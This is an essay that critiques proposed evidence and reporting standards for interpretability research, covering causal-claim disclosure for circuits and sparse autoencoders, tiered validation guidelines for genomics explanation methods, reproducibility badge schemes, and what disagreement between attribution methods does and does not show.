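The sparse autoencoder assumptions look the weakest. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, and features of the larger one broke down into combinations of the smaller one's. If a paper claims to have found "the model's feature for deception", that result may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder. Showing that behaviour changes when the feature is turned up does not rule this out, because a feature can affect behaviour even if another autoencoder would split it into three.

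The features researchers find also depend on the text they use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that Kissane and colleagues found using chat-formatted data, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) objects that researchers usually validate sparse autoencoders and similar replacement networks on unaltered text. Ladner and Althoff searched for paraphrases that would disturb the 20 most active features in five model families. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the average Jaccard index to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. However, GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of these small paraphrases, so some of the change in features may correctly reflect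 a change in the model's behavior.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a simpler way to match claims to evidence. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, authors may say that the layer contains information about refusal. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, they may say that intervening there affects refusals on the tested prompts. Neither result justifies calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also want papers to state which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. Lin and Liu don't explicitly require this but should, because a list of assumptions is much easier to judge alongside the rival explanations it rules out.

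### The five requirements and the indirect-object circuit

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
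4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Their worked example is the best-known circuit for the Mary and John task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It contains 26 attention heads in seven groups, though Lin and Liu say 10 heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

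Under the first two requirements, the abstract would say that the paper makes a causal claim based on activation patching, assuming circuit completeness and pathway exclusivity. The main text would list three assumptions: the circuit contains every path that the model uses for the task, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The authors would test the first two. Lin and Liu leave the fifth requirement blank, but one could fill it in by saying that, if completeness failed, the claim "this is how GPT-2 small does the task" would become "these heads can do most of the task".

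Lin and Liu present the subspace illusion as a failure that such a section would have opened to question. They add, unfairly, that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel paths. Wang and colleagues published a year before Makelov and colleagues, and they discussed parallel paths at length. When they knocked out the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They used an imaginary model with two identical circuits to explain why reproducing the output is not enough, and they designed a completeness test to catch such cases. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the results. In the hardest version the two differed by up to 3.09, compared with the full model's normal score of 3.56, and Wang and colleagues reported this as a failure.

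The illusion also occurs outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, in an MLP layer to which they gave no significant role. Makelov and colleagues rely on that circuit when they argue that the layer is normally idle. They question the practice of training a direction and then treating its effect as proof of where a model stores something, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

Disclosure would still have helped, though less. Wang and colleagues mention that the model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first, but they left those layers out of the circuit. A numbered assumption that the 26 heads cover every path would have made this gap obvious. A sentence on dormant paths would also have warned the researchers who later patched trained directions.

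### The two audits

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, picked from the main branches of the field, to show that authors rarely state their assumptions. One person did the coding. None of the ten papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation metric entirely in place of an argument about identification, and three did so partly. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were critiques of method.

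Lin and Liu say that ten chosen papers cannot show how common the problem is. Some of their coding is also harsh. For example, they record no attempt at falsification in the paper by Wang and colleagues, who ran a completeness test and partly failed it.

In the second audit, two coders independently assessed 30 papers. They found that 19 papers substituted a metric for an argument when disagreements were resolved in the authors' favor, and 26 did under a less generous rule. On whether papers disclosed assumptions, the coders agreed in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu say this low figure strengthens their case because it shows how unclear current papers are, but it could equally show that the coding rule was unclear.

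The larger problem is that the coders read only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and branch of research. An abstract can't show that the main text lacks a section on assumptions, yet Lin and Liu describe the absence of such sections in all 30 papers as their robust finding. The study's design nearly guaranteed that result. Only the ten-paper audit, which included searches of the main texts, is evidence on this point. The second audit suggests that abstracts rarely state what a causal claim depends on, which supports the first two requirements. The case for the other three rests mainly on the logic of causal claims, which is sound whatever the counts are.

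### How far a finding should generalise

A paper can state every assumption about GPT-2 small and leave readers to guess whether the result holds for any other model. The five requirements don't cover this. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which two models might have the "same" mechanism:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
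- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the word or word fragment immediately before the current one. He used the Pythia language models, which come in several sizes with nine random seeds each. In all four sizes he examined, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens of text. Their positions varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. A claim about when these heads form would therefore generalise across the Pythia models, but one about their position might not hold for another seed. Trott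 measured only where the heads direct attention, so the study doesn't establish that they serve the same function.

He offers these categories as a vocabulary, but they could easily be turned into a reporting rule. Authors would name the models they tested and say in which of the five respects they expect the finding to hold in other models. For instance, in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. They could have claimed the circuit only for GPT-2 small and listed its presence in larger models as an open question.

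The range of inputs also matters, as the refusal feature shows. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests. On that view, a score means little unless the authors say which prompts and components they sampled. One sentence stating both kinds of scope would probably prevent more misreadings than a long section on assumptions.

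### Three objections

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science. Lin and Liu answer that their norm applies only to papers that use causal language, which these researchers can avoid. This answer works for a team that says "turning this feature down reduced refusals on our test set". That is a causal claim too, but the experiment supports it directly. The answer fails when the team wants to put the fix into a product, because the effect must then hold on new inputs, however the paper described it. It also lets authors replace "causes" with "underlies" and still imply the same thing.

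Another objection is that the field is too young for formal disclosure. Lin and Liu reply that they impose no single framework and only ask authors to state the assumptions their own interventions already require. This is convincing for activation patching, since researchers can already measure interactions and search for dormant paths. It is less convincing for sparse autoencoders. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a model's "true" features, so authors can't say what evidence would show that they had recovered them. A paper that admitted this would still be more useful than one that assumed without saying so that its features were the true ones.

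The most serious objection is that assumption sections will turn into boilerplate, and it is the one Lin and Liu answer least well. They say that guidance for reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for authors to copy into their papers, which makes boilerplate easier to produce. How often authors would use the templates that way is an empirical question, but the fourth requirement allows it. Lin and Liu say elsewhere that authors must test or stress at least one assumption, yet authors can meet this requirement by only stating what would count against it. A team could paste in three assumptions, add a hypothetical counterexample to each and run no new experiment. It would be better to require one actual test, such as patching in both directions and printing both rankings, because a referee can easily see whether two rankings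 agree but can't tell from a paragraph whether the authors took an assumption seriously.

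## The view that requirements should come in tiers by effort

The tests that a standard might require vary widely in effort. A student with one graphics card can patch GPT-2 small in both directions, but confirming that a stretch of DNA controls a gene takes cells, equipment and trained staff. If journals required laboratory experiments from everyone, they would exclude most computational groups, and fewer than 3% of the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed would have qualified. But if journals required only tests that everyone can run in an afternoon, a paper could meet the standard and still prove very little.

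Tiers are a compromise in which every paper meets a minimum and teams with more resources do more. Kim, Lavrinienko and colleagues (2025) argue for tiers in data sharing in *Tier-based standards for FAIR sequence data and metadata sharing in microbiome research*, because they think a single pass-or-fail standard cannot cover the range of cases. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to explanation methods, with seven guidelines (G1 to G7) in three tiers.

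A team's tier depends on which checks it ran, not on the results. A team that runs a faithfulness test and reports a very poor score has still met the guideline.

### The minimum for every paper

Zhou and colleagues call the first four guidelines mandatory for any genomics paper that reports explanations, because they take little extra work.

Under G1, authors apply at least three different kinds of method, such as one based on gradients, one on perturbations and one on attention. They report agreement as a number, such as a rank correlation or the overlap between top-scoring positions, and treat strong disagreement as a warning. Using different kinds of method is sensible but doesn't guarantee independent evidence. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would count as different kinds under G1, yet they agreed perfectly in the earlier multiplication example, whatever the baseline. Authors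 should also vary the baseline, which isn't part of G1.

G2 covers negative controls, the biologists' term for null comparisons. It requires authors to compare their scores with random ones and, for sequence data, suggests running the same method on shuffled sequences. Shuffling is the more informative control because it keeps the number of Gs and Cs but destroys the binding pattern, so it can expose a model that relies on the letters' proportions rather than their order. But shuffling is optional, and G2 doesn't include a test on a network with random weights. A team could therefore meet the mandatory tier with a heatmap method that barely responds to what the network learned. For most attribution methods, the random-weights test needs no new training, so it belongs in the mandatory tier.

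Under G3, authors replace visual inspection with a quantitative criterion chosen before they look at the explanations. Suppose a binding site is 10 letters long, and 8 of the 20 highest-scoring positions fall inside it. Recall, the share of the site that is among the high-scoring positions, is 80%. Precision, the share of high-scoring positions inside the site, is 40%. A team that picks its measure afterwards will be tempted to report the 80%, and a referee can't tell when the team chose. Zhou and colleagues call for advance registration only in the top tier, for laboratory targets, although registering a metric is much less work than running an experiment.

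G4 addresses cherry-picking. Authors compute their metrics over all test samples and report the distribution, including the mean, standard deviation and percentiles. They can still print examples if they say how they chose them and how typical they are. The fuller tumour caption, with its best, median and worst scans, nearly meets this guideline.

### Further computation and laboratory experiments

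The moderate tier requires additional computing but no laboratory. G5 covers faithfulness and adds two tests to the masking procedure described earlier. In a sufficiency test, the researcher masks all but the top-scoring positions and checks that the prediction holds. In a comprehensiveness test, the researcher masks the top-scoring positions and checks that the prediction falls.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can give opposite results. Suppose a DNA sequence contains two copies of a binding pattern, either of which is enough for the model to predict binding, and the explanation highlights only the first. The explanation will pass the sufficiency test because the first copy alone supports the prediction, but it will fail the comprehensiveness test because the model still predicts binding from the second copy when the researcher masks the first. The circuit {A} in the earlier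 either-or model has the same fault. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether a paper needs all the tests they list, but it should include at least these two.

Under G6, authors check whether the explanations hold up when the model is confident or unsure, in DNA rich in G and C or in A and T, and in regions with different functions. If high scores overlap the known site in 80% of promoters (where a gene's transcription starts) but only 10% of enhancers (which boost genes from a distance), the average over equal numbers of both is 45%, far from the rate in either group. A team that has already followed G4 can often meet G6 by sorting its existing results into groups, so much of G6 should be in the low tier by Zhou and colleagues' own criterion.

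G7, the only guideline in the high tier, requires teams running laboratory experiments to draw their targets at random from the whole range of scores, register them in advance and report every result, including failures and inconclusive ones. The random draw matters because a team that tests only ten high-scoring sites and finds that eight affect binding can't tell whether the scores helped, because eight of ten low-scoring sites might have done the same.

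The team also includes controls. A positive control is a region that is important according to both the model and prior knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' example of a negative control is a known functional element that the method scores low. This usage is odd, because a negative control is normally a case where researchers expect no effect, such as DNA with no known function. Their version tests whether the method misses sites that matter. Both kinds of negative control are worth including.

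Zhou and colleagues consider laboratory experiments the strongest evidence, which is true for claims about biology but not for claims about the model. In the earlier example, the heatmap highlights the binding site although the model uses only the proportion of Gs and Cs. If the team mutates the site in cells, the protein will stop binding, and the experiment will seem to confirm the heatmap. A faithfulness test from the lower-effort tier would be more likely to expose the error. Moving up a tier therefore does not necessarily strengthen the same conclusion.

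### The workflow and its rule to stop

Zhou and colleagues combine the guidelines into four steps:

1. Apply several methods, measure their agreement and compare them with random scores. If the methods strongly disagree or do little better than random, stop.
2. Run faithfulness tests, compare the explanations with biological databases and identify the conditions in which they fail.
3. Use these results to design laboratory experiments, test a representative sample and report everything.
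4. Use the findings to improve the model, its training or the choice of explanation method, then evaluate again.

The rule to stop exists because a study can test only a handful of predictions in the laboratory, and Zhou and colleagues don't want teams to waste those experiments on explanations they could have ruled out on a computer.

But the rule stops teams one step too early. Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is at fault, whereas the faithfulness tests in the second step might. In Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, no pair of methods reached an average rank correlation of 0.4, so the rule would arguably have ended the work at the first step. Yet they went on to test faithfulness and learned something from it. It would be better to let teams continue with computational tests and stop them only before laboratory work.

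The rule could also hide failures. A team that stops because its methods disagree may drop the explanation from its paper, so readers would see only the cases in which the methods agreed. Journals could prevent this by requiring the team to publish its agreement figures, which it has already calculated, even if it drops the explanation.

In the fourth step, the risk is that a team keeps changing its explanation method until the scores match the known binding sites. A good match on those sites is then weak evidence that the method works. The final evaluation needs new sequences, which the workflow doesn't include.

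### Effort is not a compute budget

Zhou and colleagues set their tiers by effort and type of resource but attach no compute budget to any tier. A guideline that is trivial for one team can therefore be infeasible for another. A team with a small network can easily apply three methods to every test sequence. With a model of billions of parameters, the same "low-effort" work could take more computing than a "moderate-effort" faithfulness test on a few hundred sequences.

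The graded schemes in other sciences don't set compute budgets either, though two come closer. In *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in biodiversity research*, Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues (2025) sort papers into five levels, which they say reflect the time and computational effort needed to reproduce a result. But they assign the levels by checking which details a paper provides, not by measuring time or computation.

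*Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) proposes checklists for light microscopy in which authors provide more documentation if they have trained more of the model themselves. Authors who apply an existing model can mostly cite it. Those who retrain it on new images need to provide more information, and those who train one from scratch need to provide extensive documentation.

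Tiered requirements would work well for interpretability. A team that downloads a sparse autoencoder could report its version and settings, while a team that trains its own could also train a second one with a new seed. Referees can see what a team trained even if they don't know its budget, and a team that trained a very large model can hardly claim that it can't afford a faithfulness test.

### What graded schemes in other sciences measure

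The 2009 MIQE guidelines cover quantitative PCR, which measures how much of a particular DNA sequence a sample contains. Each item in the guidelines is either essential or desirable. *MIQE 2.0 and the Urgent Need to Rethink qPCR Standards* (Bustin, 2025) reports that the guidelines had over 17,000 citations by 2025 and had influenced journal policies.

One of its items is effectively a null comparison. To measure RNA, a laboratory first converts it into DNA. Any DNA already in the sample would inflate the reading, so the laboratory also runs the sample without the conversion step, which should leave nothing to detect. The checklist notes reprinted by Bio-Rad (2026), a laboratory supplier, list this control as essential when a team first extracts the RNA, but only desirable once the team has shown that the sample is free of DNA.

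The grade here depends on how much doubt remains, not on the team's resources. A similar rule for explanations would make it essential to test an attribution method on a copy of the network with random weights when a team first applies the method to that network, and desirable in later analyses of the same network. The test would be essential again for each new network, because a method that passes on one can fail on another.

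A 2021 scheme for machine learning in the life sciences grades analyses by how easily an outsider can rerun them. For bronze, authors publish their data, trained models and code. For silver, they also let users install the required software with one command, document the order of the steps and fix every random choice. For gold, a single command must reproduce the whole analysis. If the analysis would take too long to rerun, authors should publish intermediate results so that others can check the rest.

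A gold-tier paper's code, run with one fixed seed, could still produce the same unreliable heatmap every time, so explanation papers should report results from several fixed seeds.

Kim and colleagues' badges grade microbiome papers by how much they disclose and how accessible their data are. For Bronze, a paper must give the location of the raw DNA sequences and basic details of the samples. Silver requires more detail, such as the sequencing method, but allows restricted access to the data if the paper explains how to obtain them. Gold requires free public access and enough detail for research on new questions.

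The sequences and the sample descriptions (the metadata) get separate badges. Among papers from early 2024, about half earned a badge for their sequences, but most earned none for their metadata. A single combined badge would not have shown this difference. Papers on explanation methods could likewise get one grade for how easily others can rerun the analysis and another for the evidence that the explanation is correct.

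Kim and colleagues also wrote software that assigns the sequence badges. On papers they had graded by hand, it was right 97% of the time about whether a paper deserved any badge, but only 84% of the time about which one. Explanations would probably be harder for software to grade. It could detect that a paper reports a null comparison, but deciding whether the comparison suits the claim takes judgement.

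The numbering of Ahmed and colleagues' levels can mislead, because a Level 4 paper is not necessarily better documented than a Level 3 paper. Level 1 covers the data, code, software tools and model architecture, and Level 2 adds details of the methods and equipment. Level 3 adds statistical information to Level 2, whereas Level 4 adds information about randomness instead. Level 5 requires all of these. Of 100 papers, 22 reached Level 1, 12 of those reached Level 2, and only one reached Level 5. Only three papers gave full information about randomness, so that requirement alone kept the other 97 out of Level 5.

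| Scheme | Grades | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Low, moderate and high effort | Amount and type of evidence |
| MIQE | Essential and desirable | Disclosure, including the results of some controls |
| Life-sciences scheme of 2021 | Bronze, silver and gold | Ease of rerunning |
| Kim and colleagues | Bronze, Silver and Gold, for sequences and metadata separately | Disclosure and access |
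| Schmied and colleagues | Minimal, recommended and ideal | Disclosure, then ease of rerunning |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Levels 1 to 5 | Disclosure, as a proxy for reproducibility |

Zhou and colleagues' scheme is the only one in which higher tiers mainly reflect stronger evidence. A journal that adopted gold badges from one of the other schemes would mainly be rewarding something other than strength of evidence.

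### When the minimum becomes the norm

A mandatory minimum gives referees grounds to reject a paper that falls below it, but authors can also use it to justify doing no more. Zhou and colleagues write that following the low-effort guidelines alone would substantially improve current practice. They are probably right, but they don't say who should go further, so a wealthy laboratory can choose the low tier just as a student can.

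The surveys don't settle how serious this problem is. Kim and colleagues' software graded 2,929 papers on the human gut and gave 45.2% no grade, about 20% Bronze, 27.0% Silver and 8.0% Gold. More than half of the biodiversity papers that reached Level 1 also reached Level 2. Authors in these fields do not seem to cluster at the lowest grade. But researchers applied the schemes after publication, so none of these authors was aiming for a grade. The figures reflect ordinary habits, not what authors do once a minimum is official.

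MIQE's history hints slightly at pressure towards the minimum. In 2010, the editorial *MIQE précis* offered a shorter list of "absolute minimum standards" for journals to adopt. The list was meant to raise standards, since many papers lacked basic technical information, but researchers can also more easily treat a short list as all they need to report.

The case study *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* (Schätz and Sugawara, 2026) shows that meeting minimal requirements can prove little. It applied Schmied and colleagues' checklists to a 2022 paper in which researchers trained a network to predict whether skin cells would divide or leave their layer of tissue, and used Integrated Gradients to work out how neighbouring cells affect each other. The 2022 paper met the minimal requirements for sharing data and code, although the checklists didn't exist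 when it came out.

Schätz and Sugawara had to install software that the instructions didn't mention. The code ran without errors and produced many files, but nothing explained what they should contain, so Schätz and Sugawara couldn't confirm the published results. This is only one paper, and they chose it partly because its kind of workflow is unusually hard to reproduce. Still, it shows that authors can share everything required at the lowest level without giving others a practical way to check the findings.

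The same paper also shows why ease of rerunning and strength of evidence need separate grades. It tested its explanations on simulated cells with known rules, and Integrated Gradients recovered those rules. That is better evidence than many papers offer, even though outsiders struggled to check it. But the paper relied on a single explanation method, so it would not have met G1.

Schmied and colleagues try to keep the minimum from becoming the target. They call the minimal level non-negotiable but tell authors to aim for the recommended level, while admitting that some groups cannot yet meet all of it. Journals could do the same for explanations by making the moderate tier the default and having authors who fall short of it explain why in a sentence. A small group could say that it lacked the computing power, and a referee could judge whether that was believable.

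### Limiting the claim to the evidence

A paper that meets only the lowest tier can also make a claim that needs evidence from a higher one. Suppose a team meets the mandatory standard by following G1 to G4, finds that three methods agree, and claims in its title that the paper "reveals how cells regulate" a gene. Zhou and colleagues' guidelines do not forbid such a title, even though the team has tested neither whether the model uses the highlighted DNA nor whether the cell does.

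The remedy is to let authors claim only what their tier can support. This extends Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that a claim should match its type of evaluation. The laboratory tier and the faithfulness tests address different questions, so the limit has to depend on which guidelines a team has met, not just on the highest tier it has reached.

| Guidelines met, with good results | What the authors may claim | What needs more evidence |
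|---|---|---|
| G1 to G4 | Several methods agree, and their high scores overlap the known sites more than random scores do | That the model uses these sites |
| G1 to G5 | The model's predictions depend on the high-scoring positions | That this holds in every type of sequence, or that cells use these positions |
| G1 to G6 | The dependence holds in the conditions tested | That cells use these positions |
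| G1 to G4 and G7 | Changing the tested sites has the reported effect in the laboratory | That the model relies on these sites |
| G1 to G7 | The model depends on these positions, and the tested sites matter biologically | That the same is true of other models or cell types |

The words "with good results" are essential. A team that runs a faithfulness test and finds no difference from random masking has met G5, but that result weakens its claim that the model uses those positions.

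Authors could evade the limit by using vague verbs, such as "highlights" in the tumour caption. Referees may also disagree about how strong a claim is, as the coders in Lin and Liu's audit often disagreed about what papers had disclosed. A submission form could reduce both problems by having authors choose one row of the table and repeat its claim in the abstract. The referee would then only need to check that the title and conclusions do not go further.

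A more serious objection is that the limit ties what a group may claim to what it can afford. Two laboratories could have the same correct idea, and only the richer one could present it as established. But the poorer one can still publish the idea as a hypothesis, which is what it is until someone tests it. If it releases its model, code and raw scores, another team can run the faithfulness tests or the laboratory experiments later. The journal could then link the new results to the original paper and upgrade the claim, without the first group paying for the work.

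## What current reports leave out, and whether disagreement between methods shows error

Required reporting items take up every author's time, so whoever proposes them should show that ordinary reports mislead readers. Zhou and colleagues try to show this by surveying what genomics papers report and by running five explanation methods on a task where biologists know much of the answer. The survey is fairly sound, but the benchmark results are harder to interpret because two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

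### The survey of genomics papers

Zhou and colleagues searched abstracts in Web of Science, a database of scientific papers, for terms such as "interpretability" and "SHAP" combined with terms from genomics and machine learning. The search returned 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. A language model read each paper in full, guided by ten worked examples, and then checked its answers in a second pass.

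It found that 86% of the papers used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successes, typically without stating whether other cases were examined or whether any had failed.

One author then labelled 100 random papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time on average, and 96% of the time on the type of validation. That is good enough for the large figures, but it is weak evidence for the finding that 2.81% of papers include laboratory tests. A sample of 100 should contain only about three such papers, and the 4% error rate is larger than the 2.81% figure.

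The choice of papers is a bigger concern. One search term was "attention mechanism". Many modern networks have one, and authors often mention it in an abstract to describe their model, without explaining any prediction. Web of Science also ignores capitalization, so the search term "LIME" probably caught a few papers about lime trees. Zhou and colleagues don't describe any step to remove such papers.

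This probably doesn't change the main result. Even if a third of the 3,575 papers explained nothing and the model wrongly recorded each of them as using one method, 79% of the remaining papers would still have used only one.

The count of successes is weaker evidence of cherry-picking, because the prompt told the model to count individual examples and ignore statistics for the whole dataset. A paper that measures overlap on 10,000 sequences and prints three of them gets the same count as a paper that prints three and reports nothing else. Readers can't tell whether the examples in the second paper are typical, but none of the recorded fields distinguishes it from the first.

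### How often researchers test explanations with people

Broader surveys of machine learning have examined whether researchers test explanations on their intended users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large conferences. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of several hundred newer papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reported the lowest figure.

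| Survey | Papers | How the survey identified tests with people | Share with such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, from 2014 to 2020 | Reviewers read the papers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, from 2023 and 2024 | A language model read the papers | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, from about a decade | Keyword search, then human readers for 253 papers | 0.7% |

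The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". The second list doesn't include "study", so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not match. They found 128 papers with human tests across all fields, whereas *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 such studies in healthcare alone. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is a reasonable defence of their general conclusion, but not of their title.

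The 11% figure is also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, those mistakes alone could account for the 11%. The figure from Nauta and colleagues is the most reliable of the three but the oldest. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies they found involved domain experts.

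A missing user study isn't always a fault, because Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule requires one only if a paper claims that its explanations help people. None of these figures is limited to such papers. Evidence of faithfulness matters more for claims about the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers they reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, though this share was falling. Papers at machine-learning conferences therefore seem to do somewhat better than those in genomics, but many still offer little evidence.

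Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use these methods, and about a quarter said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29%). These percentages are rough because the sample was small and made up of volunteers, but they suggest that when a paper uses only one method, it is often chosen for convenience.

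### The benchmark on DNA binding

A paper that uses one method misleads readers only if another method, or a proper test, would have changed the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues examined this by training models to predict whether each of five transcription factors binds to a stretch of DNA. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy to predict because their motifs (the short DNA patterns they bind to) give a strong signal. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could do well on either by using only the proportions of letters. GATA1 has a short and variable motif.

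They trained three existing DNA models on about 289,000 sequences, keeping one chromosome for testing, and then applied five explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, LIME and in silico mutagenesis, all described earlier, plus DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back to the letters. The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter alters the model's predictions about the others.

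The methods' scores were only weakly related. The average rank correlation between pairs of methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from −0.021 for Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian to 0.373 for mutagenesis and LIME. The largest overlap between two methods' top 20 positions was a Jaccard index of 0.494, for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

Both measures make the disagreement look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues take 0.494 to mean agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. But two lists of 20 with that Jaccard index share about 13 positions, or two thirds. (This is the best pair, and the others share fewer.)

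The rank correlation includes every letter, even the many that hardly matter and whose order is mostly noise. Suppose two methods rank the same 20 letters of a 200-letter sequence highest, in the same order, and rank the other 180 at random. Their expected correlation is only about 0.27, even though they agree on the letters a biologist would look at.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the deletion test described earlier and averaged the predicted probability of binding as letters were masked. A low average is good because it means the prediction collapsed early. An insertion test did the reverse, starting with a fully masked sequence and restoring the highest-scoring letters first. On CTCF, the prediction fell fastest with mutagenesis and slowest with DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian. Integrated Gradients did best on most factors. On SP1 and TBP, every method's deletion score was close to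 1.0, the worst possible value.

Finally, they checked whether the highest scores fell on the known motif. They took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much it overlapped the motif. With the most accurate of the three models, the median overlap on CTCF was above 0.5 for every method. On MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and on SP1 and TBP it was close to zero.

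### What else could explain these results

Methods may disagree because they measure different things. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), because a small change in x₁ has twice the effect of the same change in x₂. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (2, 5), because x₂ contributes 5 of the output's 7. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error", and changing the baseline can also cause it.

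The Categorical Jacobian is an extreme case because it measures which letters the model treats as dependent on each other, and these need not be the letters that make it predict binding. Its correlation of −0.021 with Integrated Gradients is therefore not evidence against either method. Disagreement between mutagenesis and LIME would be stronger evidence of error, since both measure how the output changes when letters change, although LIME changes many letters at once.

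Even if this objection is right, a reader who sees one map of "important" letters can't assume that another reasonable method would highlight the same ones. Researchers who use a single method should therefore explain in what sense the letters are important, which they can do without adding a second method.

A missed motif may also come from a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. The most accurate model predicted SP1 binding correctly 87% of the time, but none of the five methods found the motif. If the model relies on the proportion of Gs and Cs, a faithful explanation should not highlight the motif. Zhou and colleagues suspect that letter proportions caused the result, but they still count it as a failure of the explanations.

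Their data make the shortcut more plausible. Only 2,313 of the 44,042 TBP sequences have an annotated motif, compared with 42,736 of about 103,500 for CTCF. If half the sequences in each set are unbound controls, about one in ten bound TBP sequences has an annotated motif, compared with four in five for CTCF. Some unannotated sequences surely contain a motif that is missing from the database, but learning the motif would probably have improved a model's predictions less for TBP than for CTCF.

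Masking the annotated motif could test whether the model uses it. If the prediction falls much more than it does when the same number of letters is masked elsewhere, the model uses the motif and the explanations missed it. If masking the motif makes no difference, leaving it out of the explanations may have been correct. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test, so the near-zero overlap on SP1 and TBP can't show that any method failed.

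The evidence on cherry-picking still holds. The paper shows a LIME map that matches the motif precisely next to one that peaks elsewhere, and reports that for most factors such misses are far more common than hits. An author who printed only the hit would mislead readers, whether the fault lay with the model or the method. This is the paper's best argument for compulsory reporting, and it doesn't depend on whether the methods agree.

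The faithfulness tests have a different weakness because they use heavily masked sequences, which are unfamiliar to the model. On SP1 and TBP, scores near 1.0 mean that the model kept confidently predicting binding as letters were masked. If it does that regardless of the order of masking, even a perfect explanation would score badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found what drives these predictions, but the test probably couldn't have detected a method that did.

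The differences between methods on CTCF are more believable, because the prediction did fall and each step masked the same number of letters for every method. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe a run with letters masked in random order, which they recommend that other researchers include.

### Disagreement outside genomics

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared whether the top features were the same, in the same order and with the same sign.

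Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on tables, news text and images. On the text, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On a dataset about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both disagreed strongly with the first pair. One would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, as in the example with (2, 1) and (2, 5).

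The results also depend heavily on the measure. The defendant dataset has only seven features, and the comparison used the top five. Any two top-five lists therefore share at least three features, and random lists share 71% on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 there would be no better than chance. A paper that reports agreement should also report the agreement expected from random rankings.

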